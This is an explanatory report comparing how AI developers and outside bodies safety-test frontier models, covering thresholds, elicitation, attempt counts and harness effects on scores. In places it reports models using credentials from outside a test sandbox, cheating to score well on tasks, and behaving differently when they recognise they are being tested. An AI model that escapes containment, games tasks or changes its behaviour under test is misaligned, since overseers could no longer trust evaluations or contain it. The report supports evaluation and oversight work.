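# Safety testing of frontier AI models: testing by each developer compared with shared testing infrastructure

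## What is tested before a frontier AI model is released, and who does the testing?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train such models. These developers (or "labs") test each new model for danger before releasing it. They have to, because a model's abilities come from training and are not written in by hand. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that a developer finds out what its system can do only by trying it, and may miss things even then.

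The developer usually also picks the tests, invites the outside testers, sets the threshold for an alarming result, and decides whether to release the model. Critics want to move some of this work to facilities or institutions that serve all developers, but they disagree about which parts to move.

### Capabilities, safeguards and behaviour

Testers look at what a model can do, whether its safeguards hold, and how it tends to behave.

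A dangerous capability evaluation checks whether a model can do something that would enable serious harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) wrote before it took that name in February 2025, sets out the main methods. The quickest is a set of questions whose answers a language model grades against rubrics from domain experts. In agent tasks, the model uses tools to work through a multi-step job, often a "capture the flag" exercise in which it must find a string hidden in a target computer system. In red teaming, specialists probe the model by hand. Uplift studies compare people who have the model with people who have only ordinary tools such as internet search. UK AISI warns against making strong claims based on automated tests alone,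 and uses them mainly to decide where to apply the slower methods.

Safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitoring that a developer puts around a model to stop people from misusing its capabilities. Testers attack these safeguards, often with jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make the model give a forbidden answer.

Behavioural tests examine what a model does when nobody has asked it to cause harm, such as whether it misreports its work or ignores a restriction to finish a task. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed computing environment. Most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping it. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos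 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

A good result on one of these properties is weak evidence of a good result on the others. Mythos 5.2 broke out less often than its predecessors, but it is also, according to Anthropic, the company's most capable model for cybersecurity engineering, so it could do more damage if misused. The tests can require opposite set-ups. A model that refuses to write attack code may still be able to write it, so a tester measuring capability may have to break the safeguards to find out. Someone testing the safeguards needs them switched on, as they will be for customers.

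### One model's path to release

Mythos 5.2 is a convenient example because Anthropic published a system card for it (the report a developer issues with a model, including its safety tests) and outsiders closely examined the reasoning.

Testing starts with a list of ways in which a model could cause harm. According to Barnett and Thiergart, evaluators usually then design proxy tasks, because testing the model on the real tasks would itself be dangerous. They try to get the model to do the proxies, and if it succeeds, they take some action, such as withholding the model until they have dealt with the risk. If it fails, they conclude that it cannot do the dangerous task either. This conclusion assumes that any model able to do the dangerous task could also do the proxy, which is false if some route to the harm bypasses the proxy. Barnett and Thiergart think that evaluators could perhaps rule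 out such routes where the threat is a human misusing the model, provided they understand the threat as well as the attacker does. For a model acting on its own, Barnett and Thiergart saw no way to justify the assumption.

Some testing is done on versions that the public never gets. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the system card by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that METR received an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the released one. METR is a non-profit that measures what models can do on their own. A reassuring result from a stronger early version carries over to the release, which would not be true if the early version were weaker.

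Testers then have to get the model to do its best, which is called elicitation. UK AISI's list of techniques includes better prompts, fine-tuning (further training on a specific kind of task), bypassing safeguards, and scaffolding (software that gives the model tools or queries it repeatedly). If testers put in too little effort, they can conclude that the model lacks an ability it has. If they tune the model on the same tasks they score it on, they overestimate its abilities, so UK AISI keeps separate tasks for tuning and scoring. UK AISI acknowledged that it was still far from being able to claim that it could get as much out of a model as a motivated attacker might.

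The developer compares the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it has said that stronger safeguards or a halt are needed. Each developer publishes its thresholds in its own safety framework, and the frameworks differ. One of Anthropic's thresholds, CB-2, concerns novel chemical and biological weapons. The evidence on this threshold for Mythos 5.2 included an exercise in which experts used the model on one of two research scenarios, about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. In the passages that thezvi quotes from the card, 13 of 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of 16 in the rare earths scenario thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, another recent Anthropic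 model. However, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model performed poorly at identifying which ideas were new.

Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached CB-2. thezvi agrees, but asks what higher number would have changed that conclusion, and describes the procedure as collecting data and then going by "vibes". This description is harsh but hard to rebut from the figures, because there is no published rule for weighing the 15 days saved, which is evidence of danger, against the feasibility score of 3, which is evidence against it.

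Thezvi rejects Anthropic's verdict on a separate threshold, which concerns how much the model speeds up AI research. Days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The estimate was for a different internal model, which thezvi considers reasonably close in ability. METR's estimate did not bind Anthropic, which judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold.

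Developers test safeguards separately, and the results can change the product. In November 2026 OpenAI found that its new GPT-6.2 models resisted jailbreaks less well than before in some respects, and it adjusted what they refuse, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Developers also check whether safeguards block harmless work. After Anthropic revised the filters on Fable 5.2, the public counterpart of Mythos 5.2, it recorded about 55% fewer blocks than in the previous version. Anthropic says the new filters are just as robust, which a reader could check only by attacking them.

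Outside organisations test models before release, often under heavy time pressure. UK AISI, METR and Frontier Design tested the model underlying Mythos 5.2. UK AISI has described a tiered system of testing. A light round of automated tests takes one to two weeks, including checks and reporting. A standard round with manual work takes about another one to two weeks, and a full round with expert red teaming can take several weeks. A surprising result at one tier triggers the next.

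After testing, the developer decides who gets which version of the model and when. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the same model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while organisations doing defensive or biomedical work must apply for Mythos, which has looser ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the preceding version, 5.1, describes the same split. Google gave cyber defenders access to Gemini 4 Carbon first, with wider availability to follow, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). A test result that would not justify withholding a model altogether can still affect these decisions.

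The system card comes last. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which has a fairly typical layout, covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and separates the tests OpenAI used to judge a threshold from "additional informational assessments". It then describes the safeguards. OpenAI concluded that both GPT-6.2 models meet its top threshold, Critical, for cybersecurity and the one below, High, for biology and chemistry, and that the larger model also reaches High for self-improvement. It released them with what it called its strongest safeguards yet, so crossing a threshold need not stop a release. Because the developer writes the card, readers depend on the developer to report the conditions of each test. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) object that public information rarely lets an outsider tell how a company ran an evaluation,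 or whether it softened or withheld a bad result.

### Who the testers are

The developer's own staff do much of the testing. Companies also hire contractors, such as domain experts and security firms, to attack a model or grade its answers. Independent research organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research, test models too. So do government institutes, including UK AISI and its American counterpart CAISI, a centre in the Commerce Department that began as the US AI Safety Institute. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists Apollo Research and UK AISI as outside evaluators of alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as its developer intends). UK AISI argues that a state body, unlike private testers, can use national-security information when it judges a threat.

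Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, sort testers by independence. In-house teams are first-party, researchers under contract to the developer are second-party, and those with no contractual tie are third-party. They concede that some cases are unclear, and the best-known outside testers are among them. UK AISI calls itself a third-party evaluator, but nobody can test an unreleased model unless the developer gives them access, and Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually do so under bespoke contracts whose terms the public seldom sees. "Outside tester" is a safer term for anyone who is not part of the developer, because how independent they are depends on the terms of access.

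### Four things that can be centralised

A proposal to centralise testing may cover the standards, the tools and task suites, the testing staff and their computers, or the power to decide on release. Any of these can be centralised without the others.

Common standards would set what every tester examines, how much effort they make and how they report, while many organizations would still do the testing. Brundage and colleagues propose roughly this arrangement, with a market of private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, that have deep access to company secrets. An "auditor of auditors" would oversee them, much as the PCAOB oversees the accountants of listed companies in the United States. They argue that companies should not assess themselves, and that nobody should have to rely entirely on governments for the expertise and agility the job needs.

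Some testing tools and task suites are already shared. UK AISI gives away Inspect, the software it uses to write its tests. In December 2026 the start-up Gray Swan launched a tracker that applies the same 17 benchmarks to models from many developers, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Gray Swan has no say in whether those models are released. Longpre and Appel propose an even narrower shared service, a coordination centre that would receive reports of flaws and send them to every affected company.

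With shared staff and computers, one team tests models from several companies. UK AISI works this way and uses its results to advise the developer and the government. It considered the science too immature for its tests to certify a model as safe.

The power to decide on release is separate from the job of testing. Barnett and Thiergart argue that regulation built on evaluations should halt development if a test shows unacceptable danger or if the developer cannot justify the assumptions behind its tests. They do not ask for a central testing laboratory, and the developer could keep running its own evaluations while outside experts review the assumptions. The US government used a looser version of this power in 2026, when it shaped releases by OpenAI and Anthropic while each company kept its own test programme. OpenAI stated in the system card for GPT-5.6 that it was starting with a small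 group of trusted partners at the government's request. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, compare this with an earlier directive that asked Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over their cyber capabilities.

People who favour "centralised testing" can therefore want incompatible things. Under the auditing scheme, a company with a bad report could still release its model, though it would face trouble with insurers, government buyers and the public. Barnett and Thiergart's rule would require the company to stop, whoever had run the test.

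### The case against lab-by-lab testing

The argument for replacing separate testing with something shared has four premises:

1. Developers' testing practices differ.
2. The differences change the conclusions, so that the verdict on a model depends on whose tests it went through.
3. Separate efforts cannot keep up as models become more capable.
4. Shared infrastructure would do better.

Each of these premises can be true while the others are false, though people who accept one often treat the rest as settled. Two companies might use quite different biology tests and both correctly find their models harmless, which would make the first premise true and the second unimportant. Or they might follow identical written procedures and reach different verdicts because one has staff who are better at eliciting a model's capabilities.

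Gray Swan's tracker found that models cheated to score well on tasks at rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. This is a large difference between models under one test, but it isn't evidence for the second premise, that two testers would disagree about the same model.

The funder Coefficient Giving has argued that evaluation is not on track to fill the role policy gives it, because models are outgrowing the existing tests, the science for interpreting scores is immature, and outside testers get too little access. Only the lack of access has much to do with each company testing separately. A central tester with the same tests and science would fall behind too. It would also face evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can change its behaviour. Anthropic found more signs of this in Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 than in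 any other recent Claude model, and said that it made real-world behaviour harder to predict.

The fourth premise compares company testing with testing by a shared body, so faults in company testing alone cannot establish it. A shared body might save money by ending duplicated work even if today's testing were adequate. It might also be understaffed, slow, or make mistakes that affect every model at once. In that case, centralising could make matters worse even if the first three premises were true.

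## How much do the developers' own tests differ?

The broadest comparison of company practice is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine AI companies until 3 June 2026, mostly from system cards, company policies and news reports. It also sent each company 35 questions, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai answered them. Seven outside experts in machine learning and AI governance then graded the companies.

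One of the domains they graded is risk assessment, which has six indicators. Three cover whether the company itself tests for dangerous capabilities, how it elicits them, and whether it runs uplift trials with human participants. The other three cover independent review of the company's evaluations, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who report flaws. Each reviewer decided how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged the reviewers' grades.

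Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral each got an F. On the institute's scale, a C means partial assessments of uneven validity with little outside input, and an F means no credible assessment.

The grades differ widely between the top and the bottom of the industry, but hardly at all among the three leaders. But a company can make up for weak tests in one area with strong ones in another, and a single grade doesn't show this. Two reviewers thought OpenAI covered the widest range of risks, while one singled out Anthropic's tests of autonomous research and scheming (covertly working against the developer). The grading sheets, which list the facts available to the reviewers, are more informative than the grades.

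### Which risks the companies test for

The sheets cover each company's flagship model at the time, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Meta's Muse Spark and xAI's Grok 4.1. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, but the sheets are still useful because the institute looked for the same items at every company.

The institute found no published tests of dangerous capabilities for DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral. Z.ai reported that its GLM-5 model scored 43.2% on CyberGym, a public test of finding vulnerabilities in real software, but presented this as a measure of performance and drew no conclusion about risk.

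The other five companies all tested for biological, chemical and cyber risks. All but xAI also tested whether their models could speed up AI research. Only Anthropic and Google had a dedicated assessment of large-scale manipulation, and they measured different things. Anthropic simulated two influence campaigns, one to suppress votes and one to polarise a country, and measured how much of the work the model could do without human direction. Google ran a study with human participants and measured whether the model changed their beliefs. The odds of a change were up to 3.6 times those in a comparison without AI. A model could do well on one of these tests and badly on the other, because a persuasive chatbot isn't necessarily able to run a network of fake accounts.

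The companies are more alike in what they leave out. The institute found no company that had commissioned an independent review of its safety evaluations or run an uplift trial on its flagship model. Anthropic had run two such trials for the earlier Opus 4.6. OpenAI had not mentioned a randomised trial since its GPT-5 system card. The closest equivalent for Google was a trial by Panoplia Laboratories, in which novices did physical laboratory work with either language models, including the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, or only the internet. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, coordinated and partly funded that trial, so this expensive kind of test is already partly shared.

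### Five ways to test for biological risk

Biology is the best area for a close comparison, because all five companies test for biological threats, which are much the same whichever company's chatbot an attacker uses. The table summarises the Future of Life Institute's grading sheets.

| Developer and model | Thresholds and verdict | Main tests | Versions with safeguards off | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
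| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | CB-1: hard to be confident, but protections needed; CB-2: not reached | Red teaming by 11 experts, long virology tasks, virology questions, evading DNA-order screening, sequence design | Used in the company's own tests | Expert scoring, other models |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | High: treated as reached; Critical: not reached | Virology and laboratory questions, tacit knowledge, protein and DNA design | Given to outside testers | 19 PhDs on one test, 12 on another |
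| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | CBRN Uplift Level 1: not reached, nor the alert threshold below it | Multiple-choice and open questions, red-teaming scenarios | Given to outside testers | What people can find on the web |
| Meta, Muse Spark | "High risk" without safeguards, "moderate or lower" with them | Scientific knowledge, laboratory troubleshooting, research tasks with tools | Used in the company's own tests | Other models |
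| xAI, Grok 4.1 | No rating | Knowledge, troubleshooting, reading papers, cloning, chemistry | Used in the company's own tests | Human scores, other models |

The developers' tests overlap somewhat, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all use virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. However, OpenAI used 350 unpublished questions that included images, while xAI used only text questions, so the scores can't be compared directly.

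OpenAI's human baselines are the most specific. On one test, which asks what went wrong in 52 laboratory protocols, an expert at the 80th percentile scored 36.4%, so a model that scores 40% is better at that task than most experts. Meta mainly compared Muse Spark with other models, which shows whether it adds to the danger from models already on the market but not whether it outperforms a trained biologist.

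The phrase "safeguards off" also covers different arrangements. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes two, along with a third arrangement that had every safeguard on, as customers would get it. In the first, OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that screen conversations for dangerous biology, but the model could still refuse by itself. In the second, OpenAI had removed the model's own safeguards too. An early variant of the first kind rarely refused to help with evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused every such request. The variants with full safeguards had refused all along. If a card describes the version testers used only as "without safeguards", a reader can't tell which layer they were testing or whether the model held back some of its ability.

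Elicitation varies as well. Anthropic gave Opus 4.7 specialised biology software and search tools for its long virology tasks. Meta also used specialised tools for some tasks, but it ran its most sensitive tests on an isolated cluster without any outside tools and described the result as a lower bound. That was enough for Meta's purpose because the model looked dangerous anyway, but a lower bound would have been much weaker evidence that the model was safe.

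Google ran its biology tests in Deep Think, a mode in which the model uses more computing power on each answer. The extra computing power often brings out more of a model's ability, but in Google's cyber tests the same model did significantly worse with Deep Think on. A company that tests only the mode that uses the most computing power can therefore underestimate what its model can do.

Scores also depend heavily on how many attempts a model gets. On Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.7 solved 96% of a 35-challenge subset on a single attempt. Meta reported results on the same benchmark for anything from one to 30 attempts. OpenAI used a different set of professional-level challenges and counted a success if any of 12 attempts worked. If a model solves a certain challenge one time in ten, its chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts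 is 1 − 0.9^*k*, which is 10% for one attempt, 72% for 12 and 96% for 30. Many attempts are appropriate if an attacker can keep trying unnoticed, but only one if a failure would raise the alarm. Comparing the percentages without accounting for the number of attempts therefore means comparing test designs more than models.

### Why the labels don't line up

Each company uses its own terms for the conclusions it draws from its tests. The closest match in biology is between Anthropic's CB-1 and OpenAI's High. Anthropic defines CB-1 as the ability to meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework defined High as the ability to meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat.

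The next levels up, CB-2 and OpenAI's Critical, match less closely. CB-2 covers models that could replace the rare expert talent that limits the development of novel weapons. The 2025 version of Critical covered models that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, but also models that could complete the whole engineering cycle without human intervention. OpenAI therefore relied on tests of autonomous laboratory and design work when it placed GPT-5.5 below Critical. A model that was excellent at carrying out a known procedure but poor at judging new ideas might reach Critical but not CB-2.

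Google calls all its thresholds "critical capability levels", but its first level for biology concerns significant help to attackers with low to medium resources, so it is closer to OpenAI's High than to OpenAI's Critical. Meta's final rating describes the risk that remains once the safeguards are on, so Muse Spark could be "moderate or lower" on Meta's scale and High on OpenAI's even if the two companies agreed about what the model can do. xAI assigned no level to Grok 4.1.

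Meta and Anthropic also treat uncertainty differently. Meta rated the unprotected Muse Spark "high risk" because it could not rule out that the model would substantially contribute to an attack. Anthropic put Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 "with some uncertainty". If Anthropic had applied Meta's rule, that uncertainty might have been enough to put the model above the CB-2 threshold. This difference in the burden of proof could matter more than any difference in the tests, but it is easy to miss because it appears in the wording of the conclusions.

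The mismatch is greater in cybersecurity. OpenAI rates the GPT-6.2 models Critical, but the sheet for Opus 4.7 records no threshold decision for cyber under Anthropic's framework. Anthropic also discusses the cyber results for Claude Opus 5.5, its September 2026 model, separately from the thresholds. The cards give no basis for concluding that OpenAI's models are more dangerous, though a reader could easily draw that conclusion from seeing "Critical" on one company's card and no rating on the other's.

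A label can be hard to interpret even within one company. In the spring OpenAI kept GPT-5.5 below Critical because it could not, on its own, produce complete working attacks on hardened real-world targets. By November GPT-6.2 Astra was above the Critical threshold. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts in a test built on recent browser vulnerabilities, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. But no model succeeded against a fully protected target, and the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved. The two ratings are consistent if "hardened" and "fully protected" describe different targets, but a reader would need the exact test conditions to know whether they do.

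Anthropic updated CB-2, its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, during the year, and its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists the new version. The automated tests for that threshold have changed more slowly. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the Mythos 5.1 decision, found that the newest automated test for CB-2 was an RNA design task from the card for Opus 4.8, which came out in May. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic reasoned partly that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. This is reasonable for one small step, but a series of small steps can add up to a large one even if no single comparison looks alarming.

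For AI research, OpenAI measures what a model can do in a test, while Anthropic measures AI's effect on the company. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on set tasks, such as finding 41 real bugs from its own research experiments. Anthropic asks whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in its pace of development, and whether the model could stand in for its research staff. OpenAI's High rating for GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's milder verdict on Mythos 5.2 could therefore both be right, even if the models were equally good at research.

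### What the reports leave out

In 2025 McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed STREAM, a standard with 28 criteria for reporting tests for chemical and biological risks. Developers who follow it report, among other things, which version of the model they tested, how people did on the same test, and which results would have overturned the conclusion.

Current cards do fairly well on the first of these. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta released the same versions they had tested in their final round. Google modified Gemini 3.1 Pro after its final round, but described the changes. It also referred readers to its report on the earlier Gemini 3 Pro for much of the method, leaving them to work out which details still apply.

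Developers rarely state in their cards what result would have changed the verdict. For its assessment of GPT-5.5's biology skills, OpenAI set numerical thresholds in advance for the tests most relevant to Critical. In its card for GPT-6.2, OpenAI also lists the tests for High and Critical separately, so readers can at least see which results were meant to count towards each verdict. Anthropic gives no numerical threshold for CB-2.

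A longer report doesn't necessarily solve this. Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon, announced in September 2026, has 14 pages, and the accompanying safety report has 217. thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, complains that he often could not tell what a score meant. He also found that Google switched between two older models for comparison, so that Argon always came out ahead. In its summary, Google admits it cannot rule out that Argon has reached several of the company's thresholds, which is more useful to an outsider than many of the scores.

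The safety frameworks have the same weakness. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues, scored twelve companies' frameworks against risk-management principles from other dangerous industries, with results from 8% to 35%. Five of the nine companies in the 2026 index had a framework. Their grades ranged from B- for Anthropic to D for xAI, and reviewers again found that the thresholds were rarely numerical.

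Reviewers also struggled to find out who acts on a bad result. OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, Meta's framework gives the board no power over deployment, and xAI's doesn't name a decision-maker. Two companies could therefore run the same test, get the same score and make different decisions about the model.

Companies that build products on these models report even less. The AI Agent Index, a survey of systems that use tools to carry out tasks, found no published internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents it covered.

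### Do these studies measure testing or disclosure?

All of these comparisons depend on what companies choose to publish. A company might test carefully but publish little, perhaps because a detailed account of a biology test could help an attacker, or it might publish a long report about mediocre tests. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't easily distinguish poor transparency from poor practice and that it has to assume official reports are true.

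This objection is strongest against the F grades. For DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral, the evidence on dangerous capability tests is a lack of published documents. Chinese law requires some security assessments before release, and a company that reports to its regulator has less reason to publish. However, the institute found no binding national rule in China that covers frontier risks, so those assessments may not cover biological weapons or loss of control. Z.ai is a clearer case because it said in the survey that it had commissioned no outside testing before release.

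The index also contains some errors. Its summary describes Meta's reward programme as covering catastrophic risks, but its grading sheet describes a programme restricted to privacy and security flaws. OpenAI's overall grade is a C in the tables and a C+ in the text. These errors don't affect the broad ranking, but they are a reason not to put much weight on a difference of half a grade.

The objection is much weaker against the comparison of the five companies that publish results, because that comparison uses the companies' own accounts of what they did. OpenAI says it counted a success within 12 attempts, and Meta says it rated the risk after safeguards. Unpublished tests might narrow some of the gaps in coverage, but they would not make the companies' verdicts mean the same thing. I therefore consider the first premise well supported for these five companies, and likely but unproven for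 the other four.

### How much of the variety is justified?

Some variety is sensible. A company whose model is well behind the frontier has less reason to pay for months of expert red teaming, and DeepSeek was outside the top ten when the institute chose its companies. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models similarly lets a developer skip outside evaluators if its model is demonstrably as safe as one already assessed. A model that controls a computer also needs tests that a plain chatbot doesn't, and a company that sells one model with two levels of safeguards, as Anthropic does with Fable and Mythos, has to test both.

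Different tests can also catch different problems. If every company had used only the same virology questions, the results from a model that had learned those questions would have misled all of them. We learn more from Google's study of persuasion and Anthropic's simulated campaigns together than we would if both companies had run the same test.

These arguments justify using different tests, but not leaving out the number of attempts or using "critical" for two different levels of danger. Companies could keep their own tests and still report the conditions in the same way, and shared definitions would not stop anyone from inventing a better test.

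The companies have a practical reason to want this. According to the index's reviewers, several frameworks now let a developer relax its requirements, or drop a planned pause, depending on what its competitors do. To apply such a clause honestly, a developer has to judge whether a rival's model is as dangerous as its own and whether the rival's safeguards are weaker. It would currently have to do so using a rating of "Critical" on one card, "moderate or lower" on another and no rating on a third.

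## Do different testers get different results from the same model?

The second premise of the case against lab-by-lab testing is that the verdict on a model depends on whose tests it went through. The relevant evidence comes from cases in which one model got different results under different test conditions, and from exercises in which several testers examined the same model.

There is strong evidence that different testers get different scores from the same model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a set of puzzle games with one piece of test software and 99.9% with another. Three government institutes gave one model the same reading test and got scores more than nine points apart. It is much harder to find two testers who reached opposite conclusions about whether a model was dangerous, partly because testers rarely repeat each other's work.

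### What can change a score

Two testers may be testing different models under the same name, as with the successive variants of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio received. With open models, whose files anyone can download, results can also depend on which company runs the model. Some providers store the model's numbers at lower precision or limit how much text it can take in, and either can weaken it. In the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), government bodies from nine countries and the European Union discuss this problem and advise testers to compare early results with published scores, in case they are testing a degraded copy.

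Testers run a model inside a harness, software that gives the model a task and tools and scores the outcome. The harness also limits how many tokens (chunks of text) the model can read and write, and sets the temperature, which controls how random the output is.

In 2025 members of the network measured how much such settings matter. They tested two open models, labelled E and F, on two public sets of hacking challenges, Cybench and the easier Intercode. They agreed on a baseline of ten attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, then varied the settings. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that model E's success rate on Intercode was 67.5% with the ordinary prompt but 62% when it was prompted to reason step by step. When the testers removed the Python tool, both models usually found a workaround, but token use on Intercode rose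 about 13-fold for E and 120-fold for F. Doubling the token limit made almost no difference. Model E tended to waste the extra tokens, and model F usually ended its attempts early.

In a statistical analysis of the results, most settings had no substantial effect on success, and the choice of benchmark mattered most. However, neither model was good at the harder tasks, and UK AISI acknowledges in *International joint testing exercise* that a tight token limit might hold back a more capable model. It also found that faults in the test machines had affected 13% to 40% of the tasks the models failed, so the success rates may be too low.

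The two accounts of the exercise differ on which model was more sensitive to temperature. Seah and colleagues found that model E did worse at high temperatures and that model F was less sensitive, while UK AISI reports the reverse, presumably because someone swapped the labels.

Grading is another source of variation. In a hacking challenge the model either finds the hidden string or doesn't, but whether an agent has handled private information safely is partly a matter of judgement. The other half of the exercise covered fraud and data leaks in nine languages. Two language models graded the agents' behaviour, and they disagreed with human graders in about 23% and 28% of cases. The language models were more lenient in most languages, so a tester who relied on them would tend to report a safer agent than one who used human graders. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute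 (2026), which ran a follow-up, think some of these inconsistencies may come from differing opinions about a task and its context, and a better grading model would not settle such differences of opinion.

### How attempts and chance can reverse a verdict

A difference of a few points doesn't matter when a model scores far below a threshold, but near the threshold, the number of attempts alone can determine whether the model reaches it.

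Suppose two developers test identical models on the same hacking tasks, and both have said that a success rate of 20% calls for stronger safeguards. The model succeeds in 5% of attempts. The first developer allows one attempt per task, reports 5% and releases the model as it is. The second allows ten attempts and counts a task as solved if any of them works. If the attempts are independent, its success rate is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, so it has to add safeguards. Five attempts per task would be enough to pass the 20% threshold, because the rate is 18.5% with four attempts and 22.6% with five.

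To convert one developer's figure into the other's fairly, a reader needs the results for each task as well as the average, because the calculation assumes that the model has the same 5% chance on every task. If the model always solves 5% of the tasks and never solves the rest, ten attempts still give a score of 5%. On Intercode, model F solved 45 of the 79 tasks on some attempts and failed them on others, so its score would have depended heavily on the number of attempts.

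Chance can also reverse a verdict. If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, its estimated success rate is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true success rates compatible with the result) runs from about 7% to 65%, well below and well above the 20% threshold. Even if the true rate were exactly 30%, about one in seven testers making ten attempts would see at most one success and report a rate below the threshold.

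With 30 successes in 100 attempts, the range narrows to about 21% to 40%. Narrowing it to five points either side takes more than 300 attempts. That many attempts is practical for multiple-choice questions, but much less so for a task on which an agent works for hours.

Testers also learn little about other tasks by running the same ones more times. The US standards agency, NIST, distinguishes between benchmark accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions, and generalised accuracy, which is its accuracy across the larger population of similar questions. Safety decisions usually depend on generalised accuracy, because attackers aren't limited to the tasks a tester chose. NIST used statistical models to estimate generalised accuracy for 22 frontier models on three benchmarks. Its estimates were more precise than those simpler methods give from the same data, but they relied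 on extra assumptions. Two testers could report different margins of error for the same results and both be right, if one was estimating benchmark accuracy and the other generalised accuracy.

### One model on two harnesses

The clearest case of a harness changing a result comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC-AGI-3 isn't a safety test, but a harness can change the result of any long task in the same way.

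In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why its model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the low score to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. As a result, Sol had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it needed about a sixth as many output tokens.

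ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, later tested GPT-6 Astra both ways. Its Standard harness is the same for every developer's model and carries forward only the notes the model selects. Its Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compresses long histories. The scores below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and are for the same set of games.

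| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness with maximum effort. The best adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. The effort setting hardly affected the score in the adapter but changed it by up to 45 points in the Standard harness.

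ARC Prize defends using both harnesses because they measure different things. The Standard harness gives a like-for-like comparison between developers, and the adapter measures what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. For a dangerous capability test, the adapter's figure is usually more relevant, because an attacker with access to the model can use those features too. OpenAI has an interest in the higher number, but its argument is still good because anyone who uses its programming interface can use the two settings. Someone who wants to rank companies has more reason to prefer the Standard harness.

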